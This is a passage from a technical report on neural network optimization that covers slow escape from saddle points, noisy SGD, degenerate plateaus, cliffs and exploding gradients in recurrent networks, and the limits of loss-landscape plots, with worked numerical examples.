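Networks often have lines of saddles, such as those that duplicate units create. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the theorem to saddles that are not isolated and to some functions whose curvature has no global bound, but the theorem still doesn't cover degenerate saddles. For this reason, the proof in *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) rules out convergence to the relevant saddles for two layers, where they are all strict, but not for three or more, where some may be degenerate.

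### A chain of saddles

The avoidance theorem does not limit how long gradient descent takes to escape saddles. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a d-dimensional function on which gradient descent passes d saddles and needs a number of steps exponential in d.

At the first saddle, the loss curves downwards along the first coordinate and upwards along all the others. While the first coordinate grows, gradient descent shrinks the others towards zero. Once the first coordinate is large enough, the weights enter the neighbourhood of the next saddle, where the second coordinate has to grow from a much smaller value than it had at the start. The third coordinate shrinks near both the first and second saddles, and each later coordinate shrinks near every saddle before its own.

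For example, suppose each step multiplies the escaping coordinate by 1.1 and the coordinates that escape later by 0.8, and all start at 0.1. If escape means reaching 1, the first five saddles take 25, 83, 278, 928 and 3,101 steps. In Du and colleagues' proof, the upward curvature is e (about 2.7) times the downward curvature, and gradient descent needs more than 3.7^(d−1) steps for d saddles, or about 136,000 for ten.

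The function is smooth and the starting point is uniformly random in a cube, so the result doesn't rely on a contrived start. However, the minima lie outside that cube, and Du and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent can be as slow when the minima lie inside it. In simulations with 5 and 10 dimensions, the time to escape a saddle grew by a roughly constant factor from one saddle to the next, as the theory predicts.

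Saddles in a row need not compound in this way. Take two separate two-layer chains with targets 1 and 0.1 and add their losses:

(u₁u₂ − 1)²/2 + (v₁v₂ − 0.1)²/2

If all four weights start at 0.01 and η = 0.01, the u weights grow by about 1% per step and reach 0.1 after about 230 steps. The v weights grow by only 0.1% per step and take about 2,350 steps. In between, the u chain fits its target and the loss levels off at nearly 0.005, close to a second saddle. But the v weights have been growing since the first step, so the time spent at the first saddle shortens the wait at the second. The exponential delay requires the loss to curve upwards along the later escape directions at the earlier saddles.

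This kind of staged learning is well known in linear networks. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) reviews earlier work in which the strengths of the components of the input-output relation set the order and timing of the drops in the loss.

Rounding can make gradient descent stall permanently where it would otherwise escape after an exponentially long time. The avoidance theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes exact arithmetic. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) arranges saddles like a staircase, so that two coordinates take turns shrinking and growing. In a simulation with nine saddles, gradient descent eventually stopped permanently. One coordinate had come so close to a saddle's centre line that rounding placed it exactly on the line, where the gradient along the escape direction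 is zero. In the numerical example with factors of 1.1 and 0.8, the fourth coordinate is only about 10⁻³⁸ when its turn to grow comes, far below the smallest difference that standard 64-bit numbers near 1 can represent, which is about 10⁻¹⁶.

### Adding random kicks

When Zuo added independent random noise to every step, the runs passed all nine saddles and reached the minimum. In *Escaping From Saddle Points* (2015), Rong Ge and colleagues had proved more generally that gradient descent with added noise gets close to a local minimum in a polynomial number of steps if all the saddles are strict.

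Their bound still grew steeply with the number of weights. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) reduced that growth to a power of the logarithm of that number. The method takes ordinary gradient steps until the gradient norm falls below a threshold. It then adds a random vector from a small ball to the weights, and waits a set number of steps before it can do so again.

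The logarithm can be seen in a quadratic saddle. A random kick of length r in d dimensions has a component of about r/√d along the escape direction, so escape takes about ln(√d/r)/(η|λ|) steps. With r = 10⁻⁶ and η|λ| = 10⁻⁵, this is 1.4 million steps for one weight and 2.4 million for a billion weights. Kicks also keep delays from compounding across a chain of saddles. If each kick in the numerical example left a displacement of 0.01 along the current escape direction, every later saddle would take at most 49 steps to escape.

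The guarantee is that SGD reaches a point where the gradient norm is at most ε and the most negative curvature is no lower than −√(ρε), where ρ bounds how fast the Hessian changes. The bound on the number of steps grows as 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Making the curvature tolerance √(ρε) ten times smaller requires an ε 100 times smaller, which raises the bound by a factor of 10,000. On a single quadratic saddle, escape takes only ten times as long when the negative curvature is ten times weaker, so these worst-case bounds are poor forecasts of actual waiting times.

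### Is mini-batch noise enough?

Plain SGD adds no artificial noise, but its mini-batch gradients are noisy already. Suppose this noise has standard deviation s along the escape direction. Each step adds a random displacement of size ηs, and the saddle amplifies every one of them. After T steps, the typical displacement is about

√(ηs²/(2|λ|) · (e^(2η|λ|T) − 1))

For η = 0.01, |λ| = 0.001 and s = 0.01, this reaches 1 after about 380,000 steps, even if SGD starts exactly on the saddle. The noise-free run from δ = 10⁻⁶ took 1.4 million steps.

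The calculation requires noise along a particular direction, which mini-batches might not supply. For example, if all the training inputs lie in a low-dimensional subspace, the noise in some directions is zero. In *Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients*, Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that the squared component of the mini-batch gradient along the most negative curvature averages more than a fixed positive constant at every point. Under this assumption, SGD finds a point with almost no negative curvature in a polynomial number of steps. They call the method "vanilla SGD", although it periodically takes a larger step to amplify the noise. Their bound on the number of steps grows as 1/ε¹⁰, which is 10²⁰ at ε = 0.01.

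To see whether networks satisfy the assumption, Daneshmand and colleagues examined MNIST classifiers of various widths and depths, each at 30 random settings of the weights. As the number of weights grew, the component along the direction of most negative curvature shrank for random noise but not for the gradients of individual examples. These gradients also varied more along directions of stronger curvature.

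Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues object in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) that the constant in the assumption generally shrinks in proportion to 1/d, so the number of steps still grows as d⁴. The MNIST measurements suggest that networks may be an exception. However, those measurements used gradients scaled to the same length, so they show the direction of the noise but not its size. They were also taken at random weights, not near saddles.

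| Source | Method | Main condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | gradient descent, random start | η below 1/L | avoids strict saddles, no time limit |
| Du and colleagues | gradient descent, random start | a specially built function | exponential time |
| *Escaping From Saddle Points* | noise added to every step | all saddles strict | polynomial time |
| Jin and colleagues | occasional random kicks | bounded curvature that changes at a bounded rate | polynomial time, nearly independent of dimension |
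| Daneshmand and colleagues | SGD with periodic larger steps | mini-batch noise along the most negative curvature | polynomial time |

The size of the noise matters because the noise can vanish at the saddle. In a network with at least two layers and all its weights at zero, the gradient for each weight contains a product of weights from the other layers, so it is zero for every training example. Every mini-batch gradient is therefore zero, and SGD stays where it is.

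Noise that fades near the saddle can even pull SGD towards it. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one weight, w. Each mini-batch has the loss xw²/2, where x is 1 or −2 with equal probability. The average loss is −w²/4, so w = 0 is a maximum and full-batch gradient descent moves away from it. With η = 0.8, each SGD step multiplies w by either 0.2 or 2.6. The average multiplier is 1.4, but one step of each kind multiplies w by 0.52, so a typical run shrinks towards the maximum. A few runs grow so much that the average still rises, as with the signal in random deep chains.

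In this example, SGD escapes at any learning rate below 0.5. At η = 0.1 the multipliers are 0.9 and 1.2, and w typically grows by about 4% per step. Even with a tuned learning rate, escape can be slow. If x is 1 or −1.1, the best rate up to 1 is about 0.045, and w then typically grows by only 0.11% per step. It takes about 12,000 steps to grow from 10⁻⁶ to 1, while full-batch gradient descent with η = 1 takes 284.

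Ziyin and colleagues found the same trap in a network with one squared hidden unit and random targets of −1 and 2. With a learning rate of 0.001, training reached the minimum, where the loss is 2.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, all 1,000 runs ended at the saddle where both weights are zero and the loss is 2.5. Ziyin and colleagues call their constructions toy examples and leave open whether larger networks behave this way.

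The two-layer chain gives an idea of how much noise the trap requires. Let its target y vary from example to example with mean 1 and standard deviation s. When both weights equal the same small number w, an SGD step multiplies w by about 1 + ηy. The logarithm of this factor averages roughly

η − η²(1 + s²)/2

which is positive unless s² exceeds about 2/η. At η = 0.01, s would have to be more than 14 times the average target for SGD to be drawn to the saddle. With less noise than that, SGD escapes, though the noise does not speed up a typical run.

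Dudukalov, Logachov and colleagues prove in *Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (2025) that, for losses with a single weight and under suitable noise conditions, SGD reaches the minimum of the basin where it starts, unless it starts too close to a local maximum. If it starts too close, it can stay near the maximum for a long time, but it does not remain stuck there if the maximum is sharp.

### Degenerate saddles

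A degenerate saddle has no negative curvature to amplify a displacement. Rawal and DeWeese calculated the escape time for networks whose first r layers start with small weights, of size ε, and whose remaining layers start with weights of ordinary size.

The scalar chain contains the main idea. Let the r small weights all equal w, and let the product of the other weights and the target both be 1. The gradient for each small weight contains the product of the other r − 1 small weights, so near zero

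dw/dt = w^(r−1)

Here t is training time under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. A run with a small learning rate η covers a time t in about t/η steps. For r = 2, w grows at a rate proportional to itself, as it does near any strict saddle. For r = 3 the rate is w², so at w = 0.01 the weight grows at 1% per unit of time instead of 100%. Solving the equation gives the time w takes to rise from ε to a small threshold θ:

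- r = 1: θ − ε
- r = 2: ln(θ/ε)
- r ≥ 3: (ε^−(r−2) − θ^−(r−2))/(r − 2)

| Small layers r | Growth as ε shrinks | Time from ε = 0.01 to θ = 0.1 | Steps at η = 0.01 | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | 0.09 | 9 | almost none |
| 2 | log(1/ε) | 2.3 | 230 | 30% longer |
| 3 | 1/ε | 90 | 9,000 | about 2 times as long |
| 4 | 1/ε² | 4,950 | 495,000 | about 4 times as long |
| 5 | 1/ε³ | 333,000 | 33 million | about 8 times as long |

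Rawal and DeWeese proved that the same dependence on ε holds for wide nonlinear networks. In a linear network, gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers constant, so small layers that start out alike grow together. A nonlinear activation breaks this rule, but a smooth activation is almost linear near zero, and the violation stays negligible until the network escapes the flat region. Layers that start at ordinary size barely change before then. The exponent therefore depends on the number of small layers, and the total depth affects only a constant factor.

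The stall time is also proportional to 1/Γ, where Γ is the length of the vector found by averaging target times input over the data. Γ measures how strongly the target correlates linearly with the inputs. If the target is a sum of several features, their contributions to this average can partly cancel, which makes Γ smaller and the plateau longer. With a single output, the features together drive one escape from the plateau instead of a series of separate ones.

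The proof assumes gradient flow, squared loss, fully connected layers and a smooth activation that is 0 at 0 and has a positive slope there. These activations include tanh but not ReLU. The starting weights must also give the output a small positive correlation with the linear part of the target. The theorem gives the exponent but not the constant factor, so Rawal and DeWeese fitted one constant for each r at a single value of ε and used it to predict the other escape times. The predictions closely matched training on inputs from MNIST and CIFAR-10 for r from 2 to 5. They report that the law also held for ordinary gradient descent and SGD.

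### A target with no linear part

The law does not apply when Γ is zero, as it is when the inputs are symmetric around zero and the target is the same for x and −x. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) analyses such a case, in which a student network with p hidden units learns from a teacher with p* units. Every unit squares the weighted sum of its N inputs, and SGD uses each example only once.

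Training first adjusts the lengths of the student's weight vectors, which lowers the loss a little. It then reaches a plateau, where the student's vectors are almost perpendicular to the teacher's. The plateau surrounds a strict saddle, but very few directions lead down. With N = 10,000, p* = 3 and p = 6, the Hessian has about three negative eigenvalues for every 10,000 zero ones.

On the plateau, each overlap between a student vector and a teacher vector grows exponentially and independently of the others. If the learning rate is proportional to p, which worked best in Bocchi and colleagues' numerical tests, the drop in the loss grows as e^(16t/p*), where t is the rescaled training time. Random starting vectors have overlaps of about 1/√N, so escape takes roughly (p*/16)·ln N units of time. The number of examples needed is proportional to N times this, because learning N-dimensional vectors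 takes at least on the order of N examples per unit of time.

Extra student units hardly shorten the stall. They give SGD more chances to start with a favorable overlap, but they don't change the exponential rate of escape. According to the formula for the loss, going from three student units to infinitely many shortens the time to halve the loss by less than 7% when N = 10,000 and p* = 3. The analysis assumes a very small learning rate, at which SGD follows gradient flow on the average loss, so the displacement that grows comes from the random start, not from sampling noise.

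### The stall in the 50-layer chain

The chain of 50 layers with a shared weight w is an extreme case of the same power law. Its plateau leads back to a degenerate saddle at w = 0, and all 50 factors are small. While w^50 is much less than 1, each step increases w by about 50ηw^49. Treating this as a continuous motion, the number of steps needed to get from w₀ to w₁ is

(w₀^−48 − w₁^−48)/(2,400η)

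The learning rate η = 0.0004 suits the curvature at the minimum. With this rate and a start at w₀ = 0.5, the formula gives 2⁴⁸/0.96, or about 3×10¹⁴ steps, which would take more than nine years at a million steps per second. About 61% of those steps move w from 0.5 to 0.51.

| Starting weight | First update | Steps to reach w = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1×10⁻⁴ | 170 |
| 0.8 | 3.6×10⁻⁷ | 47,000 |
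| 0.7 | 5.1×10⁻¹⁰ | 2.8×10⁷ |
| 0.6 | 2.7×10⁻¹³ | 4.6×10¹⁰ |
| 0.5 | 3.6×10⁻¹⁷ | 2.9×10¹⁴ |

The number of steps SGD needs to escape a flat region grows exponentially with depth. A chain of n layers has a curvature of n² at its minimum, so the learning rate matched to that curvature is 1/n². At that rate, a ten-layer chain starting from w = 0.5 needs about 320 steps, and in deep chains each additional layer roughly doubles the number.

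The guarantees for noisy gradient descent do not ensure escape from this plateau. The gradient and curvature at w = 0.5 are so small that the starting point already qualifies as a solution if the target is a point with a gradient norm below 10⁻⁶ and no curvature below −0.001. There is also no mini-batch noise, because the chain has only one training example.

In practice, the weight would never move from 0.5. Standard 64-bit numbers just above 0.5 are 1.1×10⁻¹⁶ apart, and the first update is less than half of that, so the computer rounds the new weight back to 0.5. The next step computes the same gradient and rounds the same way, as does every step after it. In 32-bit arithmetic, the same thing happens from any positive starting weight below about 0.76.

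## Cliffs and what produces them

In the 50-layer chain, the loss surface is smooth to the left of the minimum at w = 1. The cliff begins just to the right, where the loss, its gradient and its curvature all rise steeply.

### Valleys, cliffs and unlucky batches

A narrow valley is also steep, but on both sides and all along its length. If the chain's surface were a parabola with the curvature it has at the minimum, 2,500, the gradient would be −250 at w = 0.9 and 250 at w = 1.1. The real gradient's magnitude is nearly 900 times smaller on the left and about 2,500 times larger on the right. A learning rate that is safe at one point in a quadratic valley is safe everywhere in it, but near a cliff, a rate that works well on the smooth side can be far too large a short distance away.

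A large mini-batch gradient can come from a single unusual example rather than a cliff. Suppose one of a million training examples has a gradient of 10,000 and all the others have gradients near 0. The full gradient is then about 0.01 and the surface is almost flat, but a batch of 100 that includes the unusual example has a gradient of about 100. Averaging the gradient over many other batches at the same weights can distinguish the two cases, because the average stays large only if there is a cliff.

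*Optimization for Training Deep Models* attributes cliffs to the multiplication of several large weights. It describes them as most common in recurrent networks, where each time step adds a factor to the product. Feedforward networks do not reuse the same matrix, so even very deep ones can largely avoid the problem. The published edition of the same book, Bengio, Courville and Goodfellow's *Deep learning*, explains that the slope is inaccurate in deep chains because it omits some terms. Each pair of weights contributes one such term, containing the product of all the other weights, which can be exponentially large if those weights exceed 1.

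### A wall in a network with one unit

Pascanu and colleagues illustrated the cliff with a recurrent network that has a single unit and no input:

x_t = w·σ(x_{t−1}) + b

Here σ is the logistic sigmoid. The state starts at x₀ = 0.5, and the loss after 50 steps is (σ(x₅₀) − 0.7)². The loss depends on only two parameters, w and b, so one plot can show the whole surface. The surface has a smooth valley with a steep wall along one side.

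When w = 5, the wall is at b* = 0.5 − 5σ(0.5) ≈ −2.6123. With this bias, the state stays at exactly 0.5.

| Bias | Output σ(x₅₀) | Loss | Gradient for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| b* + 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.012 | 0.15 |
| b* | 0.62 | 0.006 | −660 |
| b* − 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.34 | −0.24 |

Lowering b by 0.0002 from b* raises the loss from 0.006 to 0.34, whereas b can rise by almost 0.5 before the loss reaches 0.05. Gradient descent moves b towards the wall from both sides, where the slopes are too gentle to predict that the gradient in between is thousands of times larger.

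At b*, the state is at an unstable equilibrium. A small displacement grows by a factor of 5σ′(0.5), or about 1.175, at each step, and so by about 3,200 over 50 steps. A change in b adds a new displacement at every step, and these effects add up, so the derivative of x₅₀ with respect to b is about 18,000.

Pascanu and colleagues simplified the unit further by replacing σ with the identity and setting b to 0. The state is then x_t = x₀·w^t, and its first two derivatives with respect to w are

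t·x₀·w^(t−1) and t(t−1)·x₀·w^(t−2)

The second derivative is (t − 1)/w times the first, so when w is above 1, both grow exponentially with t at the same rate, apart from a factor of about t.

### From an exploding gradient to a wall

Pascanu and colleagues built a general argument on this example. It has four premises, and the evidence for them varies:

1. When gradients explode, they grow exponentially along some direction v. Pascanu and colleagues proved exponential growth for linear networks, under mild conditions, but only asserted it for nonlinear ones.
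2. The curvature along v explodes as well. The two derivatives above prove this for the state of a single linear unit. For other networks, Pascanu and colleagues call it a hypothesis.
3. The gradient and the Hessian's leading eigenvector both line up with v. This is a condition, introduced with an "if". Where it holds, the surface has a steep wall perpendicular to v.
4. A wide, smooth region lies beside the wall, where ordinary gradient descent can make progress. Pascanu and colleagues call this an assumption, and it is what separates their picture from a narrow valley.

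The first premise has a gap even for linear networks. The proof takes v to be an eigenvector of the recurrent matrix, which is a direction in the network's state space, but explaining a wall in the loss surface requires a direction in weight space.

For squared errors, the second premise has more support than the linear example alone provides. If e is the error and the loss is e²/2, the slope of the loss is e·e′ and its curvature is

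(e′)² + e·e″

When e′ explodes, (e′)² grows at twice the exponential rate. However, the other term can cancel it, and must cancel it somewhere on a wall of finite height. The surface bends upwards at the foot of such a wall and downwards at the top, so the curvature along v passes through zero in between, at the point where the slope is greatest. The one-unit network has this kind of wall, since its loss cannot exceed 0.49. The gradient and curvature are therefore both large near the foot, but not all the way up.

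The fourth premise holds for the one-unit network at w = 5, where the low-loss floor is more than 2,000 times as wide as the wall. It is not guaranteed to hold in a larger network.

### Basins and bifurcations

The wall at b* occurs because a small change in b can change which attractor the unit approaches. With w = 5 and b between −2.656 and −2.344, the unit has two attractors, one with a high output and one with a low output. The states that lead to each attractor form its basin, and an unstable equilibrium separates the two basins. At b*, this equilibrium is at the starting state of 0.5. A slightly higher b puts the start in the upper basin and a slightly lower b puts it in the lower one, so after 50 steps a tiny difference in b has produced a large difference in the unit's state.

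Bifurcations, parameter values at which attractors appear, disappear or change character, occur here at −2.656 and −2.344. In the early 1990s Kenji Doya suggested that crossing a bifurcation could make the gradient explode. Pascanu and colleagues replied that a crossing is neither necessary nor sufficient for the gradient to explode.

The one-unit network shows that crossing a bifurcation is neither necessary nor sufficient to produce a wall. Its wall is at b = −2.612, where there is no bifurcation. The bifurcations are at −2.344 and −2.656, and neither produces a wall for a state that starts at 0.5. When b rises past −2.344, the lower attractor disappears, but the state was already heading for the upper one. When b falls past −2.656, the upper attractor disappears, but by then the state is already heading for the lower one.

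A bifurcation can still cause a wall for a different starting state. From x₀ = 2, the state moves toward the upper attractor as long as that attractor exists. The wall is near b = −2.67, slightly past the bifurcation, because the state takes time to leave the region where the attractor used to be.

Doya also pointed out that a target may be unreachable on one side of a bifurcation. The one-unit network has a similar problem with its target of 0.7 when w = 5. An equilibrium with that output multiplies displacements by 5 × 0.21, or 1.05, so it is unstable. The network can only pass through 0.7 while moving toward another value, which requires a very finely tuned b. With w = 4 and b = −1.95, the multiplier is 0.84 and the same output is stable.

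Inputs complicate this account because they can push a state across a boundary or keep it from crossing. Pascanu and colleagues handle inputs by treating each time step as a different map. The gradient then explodes if successive maps keep pushing nearby states apart.

Cliffs are also linked to memory, because a network that stores a bit in separate attractors must have a boundary between their basins. Pascanu and colleagues point out that preventing gradients from vanishing keeps the state away from attractors and closer to these boundaries, which makes exploding gradients more likely.

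### Proofs for bifurcations

Thirty years after Doya's suggestion, *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) proved a link between bifurcations and gradients for a class of recurrent networks with ReLU units. In one type of bifurcation, an equilibrium or repeating cycle goes to infinity, and so does the gradient norm.

A single unit that repeats z ← a·z + 1 shows how this works. Its state settles at 1/(1 − a), which has a derivative of 1/(1 − a)² with respect to a. At a = 0.9 the state is 10 and the derivative is 100. At a = 0.99 they are 100 and 10,000, and both grow without bound as a approaches 1. The derivative is still finite after any finite number of steps. For example, after 50 steps from z = 0 with a = 1, it is 1,225.

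In a second type of bifurcation, an equilibrium or cycle reaches a point where a ReLU switches on or off, and then changes its behaviour or disappears. Eisenmann and colleagues proved that the gradient then tends to zero. The loss may still jump, but the jump would not be detectable from the slope at the bifurcation. This fits the view that bifurcations and exploding gradients are related but distinct.

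They also developed an algorithm that finds a network's equilibria and cycles, and used it to check whether bifurcations coincide with cliffs. In a small network with two adjustable parameters, the bifurcation curves closely followed the steep parts of the loss surface, and the loss jumped when training crossed one. A larger network with 272 parameters learned to reproduce voltage recordings from a rodent neuron, and its loss curve had several sharp jumps. They examined one jump closely and found that an equilibrium or cycle had moved off to infinity. The network's output diverged there, even though it had been reproducing the recordings well shortly before.

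Eisenmann and colleagues then tried generalized teacher forcing, which during training blends the network's own states with states inferred from the data. They proved that a strong enough blend prevents the first type of bifurcation. In an example run, the sharp jumps disappeared and training converged faster. This is evidence that bifurcations caused the jumps, although the blending also changes the training problem in other ways.

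According to Eisenmann and colleagues, one earlier group looked for a link between bifurcations and jumps in performance and found none, while another observed large gradients at bifurcations. These results are compatible if only some bifurcations affect the states that the network visits.

### Chaos makes the surface rough

Some recurrent networks settle into neither an equilibrium nor a cycle. In a chaotic network, nearby states separate exponentially while staying within a limited region. The largest Lyapunov exponent measures the average rate of separation:

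λ = lim (1/T)·log‖J_T · … · J₂‖

Backpropagation uses the same product of Jacobians. For the tanh unit with a weight of 2, each step multiplies a displacement by about 0.17, so λ = ln 0.17 ≈ −1.8. With λ = 0.1, the product grows about 150-fold over 50 steps and by a factor of 5×10²¹ over 500 steps.

Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, proved that gradients stay bounded as the sequence grows if the network converges to a stable equilibrium or cycle, but diverge for almost every starting state that leads to a chaotic attractor. The result covers both standard recurrent networks and LSTMs, so an LSTM's gates do not rule out exploding gradients. A network that reproduces data from a chaotic system, such as the weather, must be chaotic itself, so its design cannot prevent its gradients from exploding.

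Cliffs can still occur in the bounded case, because each setting of the weights has its own bound, which can become very large near a basin boundary. In the one-unit network, every b slightly above or below b* leads to a stable equilibrium, yet the gradient after 50 steps can still be in the hundreds.

Chaos also produces a different shape from the wall that Pascanu and colleagues described. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, illustrate it with the function

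0.1·sin(xw/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1

At w = 100, the ripples have slopes of up to 3.2, while the broad bowl underneath has a slope of only 0.1 at x = 5, so the gradient gives almost no information about where the bowl's minimum lies. Averaging the loss over random shifts of x with a standard deviation of 0.3 removes the ripples almost completely. The rippled surface is steep nearly everywhere, so it has no wide, smooth floor beside a single wall.

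Metz and colleagues found the same pattern when they optimised a controller for a simulated four-legged robot by differentiating through the physics. The loss surface was smooth when the simulation ran for few steps but became highly curved as the number of steps grew. Averaging over the controller's random choices smoothed the surface again, but the variance of the individual gradients still grew exponentially with the number of steps. A sampled gradient can therefore be huge even though the average surface is gentle, as can happen with an unlucky batch.

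### Cliffs outside recurrent networks

Training, like any long computation that feeds its result back into itself, can have basin boundaries. A learned optimizer is an update rule with adjustable parameters. To improve it, researchers can run it for many steps on a training problem and differentiate the final loss with respect to those parameters. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, showed that this derivative contains a product of matrices I − θH, where θ is the learning rate and H is the Hessian at each step. The derivative can grow exponentially if these matrices have eigenvalues above 1 in magnitude.

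They demonstrated the resulting cliff with the loss (w − 4)(w − 3)w², which has a minimum of 0 at w = 0 and a deeper one of about −3.1 near w = 3.6. Starting from w = −1.2, an optimizer with low momentum stops in the first minimum. With more momentum it reaches the second, and with still more it swings between them before settling in one. As momentum increases, the final loss therefore switches between two levels. The switches are smooth after a few optimization steps but become nearly discontinuous after many, just as the wall in the one-unit network becomes steeper over more time steps.

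A small neural network was similarly sensitive. Metz and colleagues trained it for 40 steps with Adam at 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, keeping all randomness fixed. The paths began close together but ended at very different weights, although the learning rates differed by at most about 1%.

There is more direct evidence from reinforcement learning that cliffs affect training. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) studied controllers for 27 games and simulated physical tasks. They plotted the expected reward along the estimated gradient, the direction that should increase the reward. In many tasks the reward stayed level or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply.

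For a test, they selected cliffs where the reward fell by at least half within a distance of 0.04 along the gradient direction. The fall also had to cover at least a quarter of the plot's full reward range, so that noise was unlikely to explain it. They then trained briefly from 12 checkpoints with cliffs and 12 without, under eight combinations of learning rate and amount of data per update.

One method, A2C, lost reward on average at the cliff checkpoints in all eight settings, by 0.3% to 8.5%. At the other checkpoints, it gained reward on average in seven of the eight. PPO, which limits how far each update changes the controller's behaviour, changed the average reward by at most 0.4% at either kind of checkpoint.

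This makes it unlikely that the cliffs were only artefacts of plotting. But Sullivan and colleagues deliberately used some poorly tuned settings so that updates would reach the cliffs, and they did not establish how often this happens in ordinary training. They also did not isolate which part of PPO protects it. Their criterion measures the drop in reward but not the curvature, so it is looser than this report's definition of a cliff.

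### What a plot of the surface can and cannot show

The best-known pictures of rugged loss surfaces come from feedforward networks. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers with 20, 56 and 110 layers, with and without residual connections. They plotted the loss on a plane through each network's trained weights, spanned by two random directions. As depth increased, the surfaces went from nearly convex to what they call "chaotic" in networks without residual connections, but stayed much smoother in networks with them.

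*Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) disputes the importance of these pictures. In its experiments, chaotic surfaces appeared almost only around poorly trained networks or where the loss was worse than random guessing. A 56-layer network without residual connections reached 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and nearly all the rugged parts of its surface had a higher loss than random guessing. On the harder CIFAR-100, moving the weights of such a network could raise the loss to 100,000.

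However, a cliff at high loss can still be harmful. In the 50-layer chain, a step that is too large can carry the weight from the edge of the plateau onto the cliff. The objection is stronger when the pictures are used to explain slow progress at low loss, where training never enters the rugged region.

The scale of the weights can also distort how sharp a minimum looks. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output unchanged, but the same absolute change to a weight now has a different effect. Li and colleagues compared classifiers trained with small and large batches. Along a straight line between the two solutions, the large-batch minimum looked sharper. When they added weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, the small-batch minimum looked sharper instead.

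Filter normalization scales each part of a random plotting direction to the size of the corresponding group of weights in the network. This allows fairer comparisons between networks but can hide differences in sharpness that matter to plain SGD. In the two-layer chain, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output, but the sharpness is 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second. A learning rate of 0.1 is stable at the first point and unstable at the second, although a plot scaled to the weights might make the two look more alike.

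Random directions are also likely to miss a cliff. In a network with a billion weights, a random direction typically has only about 1/32,000 of its length along any particular direction. If a cliff lies a distance of 1 away along some direction v, a line in a random direction has to run for about 32,000 to move 1 along v, and by then it has moved much further in the other directions combined. A smooth plot is therefore weak evidence that there are no cliffs.

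A plot along a deliberately chosen direction, by contrast, can show that steep regions exist but not how common they are. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz and colleagues acknowledge that they picked the most striking plot of a learned optimizer's surface from ten candidate starting points and directions. Many random directions were flat.

A steep slope in a correctly computed plot still shows that the surface is at least that steep at that point, provided that the axes measure actual distance in weight space. The full gradient norm is at least as large as the slope along any line through the point, and the sharpness is at least as large as the curvature along that line. The surface may be steeper in directions the plot doesn't show. How steep a slope looks is less reliable, because zooming out can make any slope look like a cliff and zooming in can make any smooth cliff look gentle.

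These limits matter for the most relevant recent measurement in language models. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) changed the weights of models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Along random directions, the scores barely changed within a certain distance and collapsed beyond it. For one model, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions did not lower the safety score at all when the typical change per weight was 0.01. When they searched for the most damaging direction, every score collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted. They describe this worst-case surface as a cliff.

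The collapse in scores is not yet evidence of a cliff in the training loss. Each test answer is scored as right or wrong, so a small change in probabilities can change the score abruptly. When Chen and colleagues used measures based on the probabilities themselves, which are closer to the training loss, they found a smooth, continuous surface. The distances are also large, since changing each of 7 billion weights by about 0.01 moves the model a total distance of about 840, and the search could move it a comparable distance entirely in the most damaging direction. Because the scores had already collapsed at the first plotted point, the curves also do not show whether there is a sudden wall or a steady slope that begins at the trained weights.

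## What one oversized step does

A gradient step that starts on a cliff can move the weight far from the minimum. In the 50-layer chain, a learning rate of η = 0.0004 is half the stability limit at the minimum, w = 1. But at w = 1.1 the gradient is about 621,000, so one step moves the weight to about −247, and the loss rises from 6,800 to about 10²³⁹. The next step moves the weight to about 10²³⁵, where the output is too large for a 64-bit floating-point number.

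Starting points closer to the minimum lead to smaller overshoots, but some of these are almost as harmful:

| Starting weight | Loss | Weight after one step | New loss | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.4 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 35 steps to reach 0.99 |
| 1.03 | 5.7 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 1.7 million steps |
| 1.04 | 19 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 10³³ steps |
| 1.05 | 55 | −1.24 | 8×10⁸ | divergence |
| 1.1 | 6,800 | −247 | 10²³⁹ | divergence |

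The step from 1.04 moves the weight deep into the plateau, where rounding would hold it permanently. Because the step also lowers the loss from 19 to 0.5, it looks like an improvement on the loss curve. So a single update can undo all the progress of crossing a plateau, even if the loss never explodes.

At this learning rate, a run that starts between 0 and 1 never overshoots the minimum, because the curvature on that side stays below 2,500. In a larger network, mini-batch noise or changes in other weights can move the network onto a steep part of the surface.

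### The catapult

Training often recovers from steps that are too long for the local curvature. In the two-layer chain with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, for example, the minima lie along a curve, and the loss's curvature perpendicular to it is w₁² + w₂², which is lowest where the two weights are equal.

Let e be the error w₁w₂ − 1, and let λ be w₁² + w₂². One step of gradient descent gives

w₁ ← w₁ − ηe·w₂

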